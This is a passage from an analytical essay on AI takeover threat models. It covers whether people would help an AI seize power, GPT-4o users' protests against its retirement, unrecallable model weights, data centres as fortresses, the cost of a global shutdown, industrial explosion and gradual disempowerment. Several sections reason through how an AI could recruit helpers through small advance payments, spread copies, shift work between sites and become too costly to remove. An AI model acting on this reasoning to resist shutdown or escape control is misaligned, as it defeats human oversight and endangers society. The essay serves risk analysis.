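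In August 2025, GPT-4o's users made removing it difficult enough to change OpenAI's decision. Keeping an old model available for a while was a fairly small concession. By February 2026, the company had an alternative that most customers accepted, and it was willing to anger the rest. Removing GPT-4o might have been harder if hospitals or ministries had depended on it, or if its users had controlled the computers it ran on.

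The protests are poor evidence that people would help an AI take power. The users wanted a company to keep offering a product, and few would have seen that as giving the product authority. There is also no good evidence that GPT-4o tried to recruit them, but an AI could benefit from such protests without planning them. Companies have commercial reasons to make a model pleasant to talk to, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The researcher saw the attachment itself as a safety concern.

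Users have also grown attached to older models other than GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users complained that its replacement was worse (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). Some of the anger may therefore come from losing any familiar tool at short notice.

### Governments that ask AI for advice

Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often used AI for a "second opinion", asking it what others had done and whether his government should think "the complete opposite". *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that other members of his cabinet also used AI in their daily work. Kristersson's remarks caused a backlash in Sweden. That same week, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would become available across the US government, according to *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments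 using chatbots?* (Min, 2025).

These examples show that officials use AI, but not that AI has changed a government's decisions. Suppose a minister makes 100 close decisions in a year and follows an AI's advice in 70 of them. If she would have made the same choice anyway in 65 of those, the AI changed only five decisions. An outsider who counted how often she agreed with the AI would greatly overstate its influence. Those five decisions could still matter a great deal if they concerned the army or the AI company.

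AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* warns that people who write laws work under pressure and may not think enough about how a chatbot is influencing them. It can even be unclear whether a politician's use of a chatbot is official. A model could influence a decision just by leaving out an option or describing one more favourably than another, and a minister might believe the idea was her own.

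Advice is still much weaker than Pizarro's control over Atahualpa, whose subjects obeyed orders he sent from captivity. Kristersson can ignore his chatbot, ask his civil servants or try another company's model, and voters can replace him. An AI that advised many officials might have more influence, particularly if they all used the same model, but each would still have to choose to act on its advice. It would have more power if officials let it issue orders, approve payments or decide which reports they saw. They would then have given it some of their authority, and they might no longer have staff who could do the work without it.

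### Would the helpers keep their leverage?

An AI's human helpers would have the most leverage while the AI still needed them. Suppose its opponents have a strength of 100, while its own machines supply 40 and its human helpers supply 80, for a total of 120. If a quarter of the helpers left, the total would fall to 100 and the AI would lose its advantage, so the helpers could ask for a lot. If its machines later supplied 110, the AI would still be stronger than its opponents even if every helper left.

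The Spaniards could treat Tlaxcala worse once they had other allies, but they still needed local people to farm, carry and fight. An AI with enough capable machines might not need people for anything. Threatening to stop work would then give its helpers no leverage, and the AI could stop paying them or break any promise to them. People who helped a human leader stage a coup would face the same danger, since the leader could replace them with AI.

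An AI may not be able to buy support simply by promising future rewards, because such promises are worth little if nobody can make the AI keep them. A sensible helper could foresee this and refuse. The AI would then have to pay in advance or give its helpers something it could not take back. Engineers might also insist on keeping control of the power supply, or refuse to build machines that could replace them.

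However, helping an AI take over might benefit each person individually even if it harms the group. Suppose an AI offers 50 people $100,000 each, paid in advance. Each person who accepts raises its chance of taking over by one percentage point, and a takeover would cost each of the 50 the equivalent of $2 million. Accepting adds only $20,000 to a person's own expected loss, so each person is $80,000 better off accepting, whatever the others do. But if all 50 accept, the chance of a takeover rises by 50 points, and each person takes on an expected loss of $1 million in return for $100,000.

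The calculation changes if the AI needs one particular person. If a single engineer's help would raise the AI's chance of success by 50 percentage points, accepting would cost her $1 million in expectation, so she should refuse the $100,000. It would therefore be easier for an AI to recruit many people for small, replaceable jobs than a few people whose refusal could stop it. The example leaves out conscience, loyalty to other people and fear of prison, all of which would make refusal more likely.

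People can only refuse to help an AI gain control if they know that is what they are doing. A clerk might approve a payment for what looked like an ordinary company, and an engineer might think she was building a data centre for her employer. Others might understand the danger but fear a rival more. Indian rulers signed subsidiary alliances even after seeing what had happened to Hyderabad and Awadh, because they had an enemy nearby. A government that expected to lose a war might give an AI control of its army for the same reason.

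## Could AI systems become too widespread or too necessary to remove?

An AI system may be hard to remove even after people stop helping it. There may be more copies than anyone can find, or the data centres running them may be inside a country that protects them. The AI might control factories that no longer need workers. People might also be able to switch it off but be unwilling to lose what it does for them. Each of these would make the system harder to remove, as fortresses, settlers and epidemics made invaders harder to remove.

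### Weights that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and nobody has a complete list of who did. The developer can take down its own copy and change the licence, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. Many downloaders will have made further copies or trained altered versions. A model can spread this way without being able to copy itself, which is the ability AISI's self-replication tests measure.

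Copying an AI model also takes little time or equipment. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized disk. A one-gigabit-per-second internet connection could transfer it in a little over two hours.

If there are 1,000 copies of an AI system and investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, their chance of finding them all is about one in 23,000. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each copy, they will miss at least one about 63 per cent of the time, so a government that waited until every copy was gone might wait indefinitely.

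But a copy on a disk does nothing until somebody runs it. To run at a useful speed, the trillion-number model normally has to fit in the memory of AI chips. If each chip holds 80 gigabytes, the weights alone need 13 chips, and a copy serving many users or doing a lot of work at once would need more. Unused copies add nothing to the AI's local strength, *H*, however many there are. Opponents who controlled the large data centres could therefore keep the AI weak without finding every disk, much as the Spaniards governed most of Peru for 35 years while a rival Inca court survived at Vilcabamba.

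Hidden copies would still be a lasting danger, because chips get cheaper and somebody might run one later. A copy already running would be a more urgent danger. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT run across several data centres, so shutting down one centre would not stop them.

### Data centres as fortresses

To run more than a few hidden copies of itself, an AI would need large data centres. Like artillery fortresses, these can't move and need regular supplies. They are also hard to hide.

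In September 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's ranking was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with about 946 megawatts of power for its computers. By November, it was second to a site at New Carlisle that Anthropic and Amazon share, which Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put at about 1,037 megawatts. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

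Epoch found these sites through company announcements, building permits and satellite images, and it sometimes estimates their power from visible cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, or roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts for New Carlisle. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain, but both are too large to overlook.

Smaller sites are easier to miss. Epoch generally includes a site only if it will eventually reach about 100 megawatts, and warns that it may miss smaller ones. An AI could spread 1,000 megawatts over twenty sites of 50 megawatts each. It could run separate copies at each site fairly easily, but training one model across all of them would be harder because the chips would have to exchange huge amounts of data over long distances.

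A power company can stop most data centres by cutting off their electricity, but that may become harder. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 announced projects of over 100 megawatts since early 2021, and finds that developers of the largest proposed campuses plan to build and run their own off-grid power supply. A campus with its own gas turbines would still depend on a pipeline that someone could close, and it would need spare parts, new chips and technicians. Similarly, the garrison at Diu could hold out against a large army only while ships could reach it.

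Reinforcements from Goa needed weeks and good weather to reach Diu, but an AI could move its work between data centres in seconds if the other sites had spare capacity. Suppose ten equal sites are each running at 80 per cent of capacity. If opponents close two, the other eight can do all the work. Closing a third would cut the total work by an eighth. Opponents would do better to close many sites at once, which Gujarat never managed with the Portuguese forts.

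Shutting down a site that runs the AI would depend more on the host country's government than on the site's walls and fences. A court or minister could normally order the owner to shut it down. If the government refused because it relied on the AI or controlled it, other countries would have to pressure or attack that government, and removing the AI could then do as much damage as a war.

### The cost of switching everything off

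*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways the United States could respond if a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, which would damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The second is to shut down the global internet. The third is to use specialised AI tools that would attack the rogue system or compete with it for computing power.

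None of these options looked reliable. The pulse could wreck power grids, but buildings would shield many of the computers inside, and other nuclear states might think they were under attack. An internet shutdown would disrupt banks, public safety, traffic control, armed forces and the systems that run essential industries. It might slow the AI's spread, but people would still have to find the existing copies, without the internet to organise the search. The AI tools do not exist yet and might themselves get out of control.

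Vermeer describes the costs but does not estimate them in money. He also leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better if the authorities knew where to look. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread widely, and he concludes that preventing that spread is far more important than preparing to reverse it.

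Even a small shutdown can have wide effects. On 20 October 2025, a software fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, government websites, messaging apps and doorbell cameras in several countries. Many customers did not know that these services depended on the same place. Most services were working again within a day, so the failure is little evidence of how people would cope with a shutdown that lasted for months. They might suffer much more or find substitutes.

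A government might also keep putting off a shutdown until it became too expensive. Suppose it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI will cause $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $500 billion. A shutdown would cost $1 trillion, so the government waits. A year later the chance has risen to 15 per cent and the expected loss to $1.5 trillion, but more hospitals and power companies now use the AI and a shutdown would cost $2 trillion, so the government waits again. Each decision makes sense on the figures at the time, yet a shutdown in the first year would have cost less than either the shutdown or the expected loss in the second.

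Officials would also need to know what they were shutting down. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key task was to establish who was responsible. After the real attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to trace it to its own agents. RAND (2026) also warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies and governments rely more on AI. Officials may then find it harder to recognise an incident that calls for an extreme response.

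### An industrial explosion

A fort needed supplies from outside, but settlers could grow their own food and raise children to replace the people they lost. An AI would be similarly self-sufficient if its machines could mine ore, generate power and build more machines without human workers. Opponents could then no longer stop it by persuading technicians to quit or suppliers to halt deliveries.

Researchers at Forethought call very rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. In the first, AI makes human workers more productive by directing them. The second brings "autonomous replicators", robots and factories that can build copies of themselves. In the third, atomically precise manufacturing, machines would assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the case for an economy that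 doubles every week, and whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has a more modest estimate, which he discussed in an interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* He used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to estimate how quickly an economy could reproduce all its own machines and buildings if labour were free. He found that the economy would double roughly once a year, even on conservative assumptions and with heavy regulation. By comparison, the economist Robin Hanson's essay *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* puts the doubling time of today's economy at fifteen years.

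A forum user who reposted the interview thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. Binder also assumes in his calculation that labour is free, which requires robots that can do almost every physical job.

The industry that would have to build such robots is still small. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. To reach 10 million a year, production would have to grow 625-fold, or double about 9.3 times. The table shows how long that would take at three growth rates and how much production would grow during a four-month lead, the estimated gap between closed and open models.

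| Doubling time | Time to reach 10 million robots a year | Growth in four months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months (recent trend for humanoids) | 4.6 years | 59% |
| One year (Binder's estimate for a whole economy) | 9.3 years | 26% |
| One week (the case Davidson and MacAskill discuss) | 9 weeks | More than 160,000-fold |

At either of the slower speeds, an AI could add little to its strength before a four-month lead ended, so it would need other ways to hold on for years while its industry grew. New Zealand's settlers similarly relied on immigrants and the British army while their own numbers grew.

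Weekly doubling would require a kind of industry that does not exist. Denain and Rivière find that a new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. They also doubt that the six-month trend for humanoid robots will last, because most current buyers want them for research or marketing, and production started from almost nothing.

Parts would run short too. Humanoids need precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. Suppliers could expand. Denain and Rivière think that if a huge demand for robots appeared at the end of 2027, production of 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible by the end of 2030. That would take up to twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with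 about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. So an AI would need more human workers in the early years of an industrial explosion.

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers and engineers run everything, and they mostly leave out robots that build other robots. Both assumptions could make their forecast too low in a world with very capable AI. Production has also grown faster than usual during past demand shocks. During the Second World War, the growth of American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year.

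Chip production would probably be harder to expand than gearbox production. Gearbox makers work to tolerances of micrometres, while chipmakers work to nanometres and need extremely clean rooms. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. New chip plants take years to build and bring into full production, as do power stations and mines. Binder argues that a shortage of raw materials would not be a hard barrier, but the supply of copper could still fall short in the next year even if there is plenty in the ground.

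One slow input can hold back everything that needs it. If robot production doubled every year while chip production doubled every three years, after six years factories would make 64 times as many robots a year but only four times as many chips. Each new robot would have to use a sixteenth as many chips, or robot production would have to slow down. Money can shorten some delays. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But that record covers only the largest site, and its owners could buy chips that might otherwise have gone elsewhere.

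### Gradual disempowerment

An AI without its own industry could still become hard to remove if people had made it part of theirs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies through many ordinary decisions to let AI do a job more cheaply or better, even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

People influence economies and governments deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have at least as much influence simply because others need their work. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies mostly employ people to make things for other people. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even an autocrat has some reason to educate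 them and avoid provoking them too far.

If AI did this work, governments could live on taxes from AI companies and would have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. People could try to protect their jobs by voting, but AI companies could spend money on politicians and advertising, and AI would write much of what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues fear that each loss of influence would make the next one harder to prevent.

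Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many can't afford the basics. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop disempowerment.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough, Tom Davidson objects that people could lose their wages without losing control. They would still own the companies, the land and the AI systems, so the income would go to them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50 per cent. He finds it especially hard to see how the few people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were honest with them and served their interests. They could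 ask what was going wrong and agree to stop it.

Davidson expects power to become concentrated among owners. Suppose a country's income is 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from property. The poorest 90% of people receive 40 of the wages and 10 of the property income, or half of the total. If wages disappear and all 100 becomes property income, divided in the same proportions as before, their share falls to 25, even though people still receive all of the income. Those who own no property would have no income unless the state provided it.

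Ownership also depends on a state that will enforce it, and formal rights can outlive the power behind them. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend the money. The comparison has limits, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were obvious to everyone at the time.

Davidson's other main argument is that a slow change leaves time to respond. He writes that it may be too late to stop an AI takeover or a coup by the time it is obvious, whereas people could study gradual disempowerment as it happened and use AI to help correct it. This would work only if people were still willing to pay for the correction. The government in the shutdown example also had time, but the price of acting doubled while it waited.

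In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the process. People organise against changes they dislike, and the fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door that people can choose whether to walk through.

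The criticism is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice and resist, but they explain how resistance could fail in much more depth than how it might succeed. Resistance could also work in the AI's favour. Jedlička lists attachment to AI among the forces that could change events, and the largest protests by GPT-4o's users opposed its removal.

### Losing the skill to do without AI

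A society could keep the legal right to switch off its AI systems and still lose the ability to manage without them. Some of the first measurements of this loss of ability come from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after, covering 1,443 patients.

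Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors missed adenomas in about 60 more people per 1,000 afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so the true effect could be small or large.

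The fall also persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result had surprised him and that he suspected doctors had come to rely too much on the AI (Rogelberg, 2025). But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings reassuring and suggests that doctors can learn from the AI.

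Even if the Polish result is right, those doctors could probably recover their skill with practice. A profession that had stopped training people would take much longer to recover. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace, even before it can. If a tenth of a profession retires each year and nobody joins, fewer than half are left after seven years. Those who remain would have to train new recruits while still doing the work.

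In the model, this kind of dependence reduces *D* rather than adding soldiers to *H*, because people who could act against the AI have more to lose by doing so. A hospital could reduce that loss by regularly working without AI for a day, as pilots practise flying by hand. Work would be slower on those days, and a hospital under pressure to save money might drop them.

### Would an AI gain if there were fewer people?

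Epidemics weakened the people who might have expelled the Spaniards from Mexico, but they also killed the workers on whom the colonists lived. Today's AI systems depend even more on human workers, who run the power stations, repair the cooling pumps, make the chips and bring the spare parts. A large loss of human labour would reduce *D*, but it would also cut almost everything in the AI's *H*, because the colonists could bring replacements from Spain and an AI has no similar source.

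Suppose an AI runs on 100,000 chips, 5 per cent of the working chips fail each year, and nobody replaces them. About 77,000 would be left after five years and 60,000 after ten. The AI would probably stop long before that, because a cooling or power failure can shut down a data centre even when thousands of its chips still work. The AI could store spare parts, but somebody would have to install them.

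An AI would depend on people until machines could do every essential job that kept it running, including repairing themselves and making new chips. Vermeer assumes that an AI dangerous enough to justify his most extreme measures might already be able to survive without human maintainers. No existing AI can do this, and judging by the figures on robots and factories, reaching that point would probably take years unless industry became far faster.

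Until then, even an AI that cared nothing for people would have a practical reason to keep many of them alive and working, but that reason would no longer apply afterwards.
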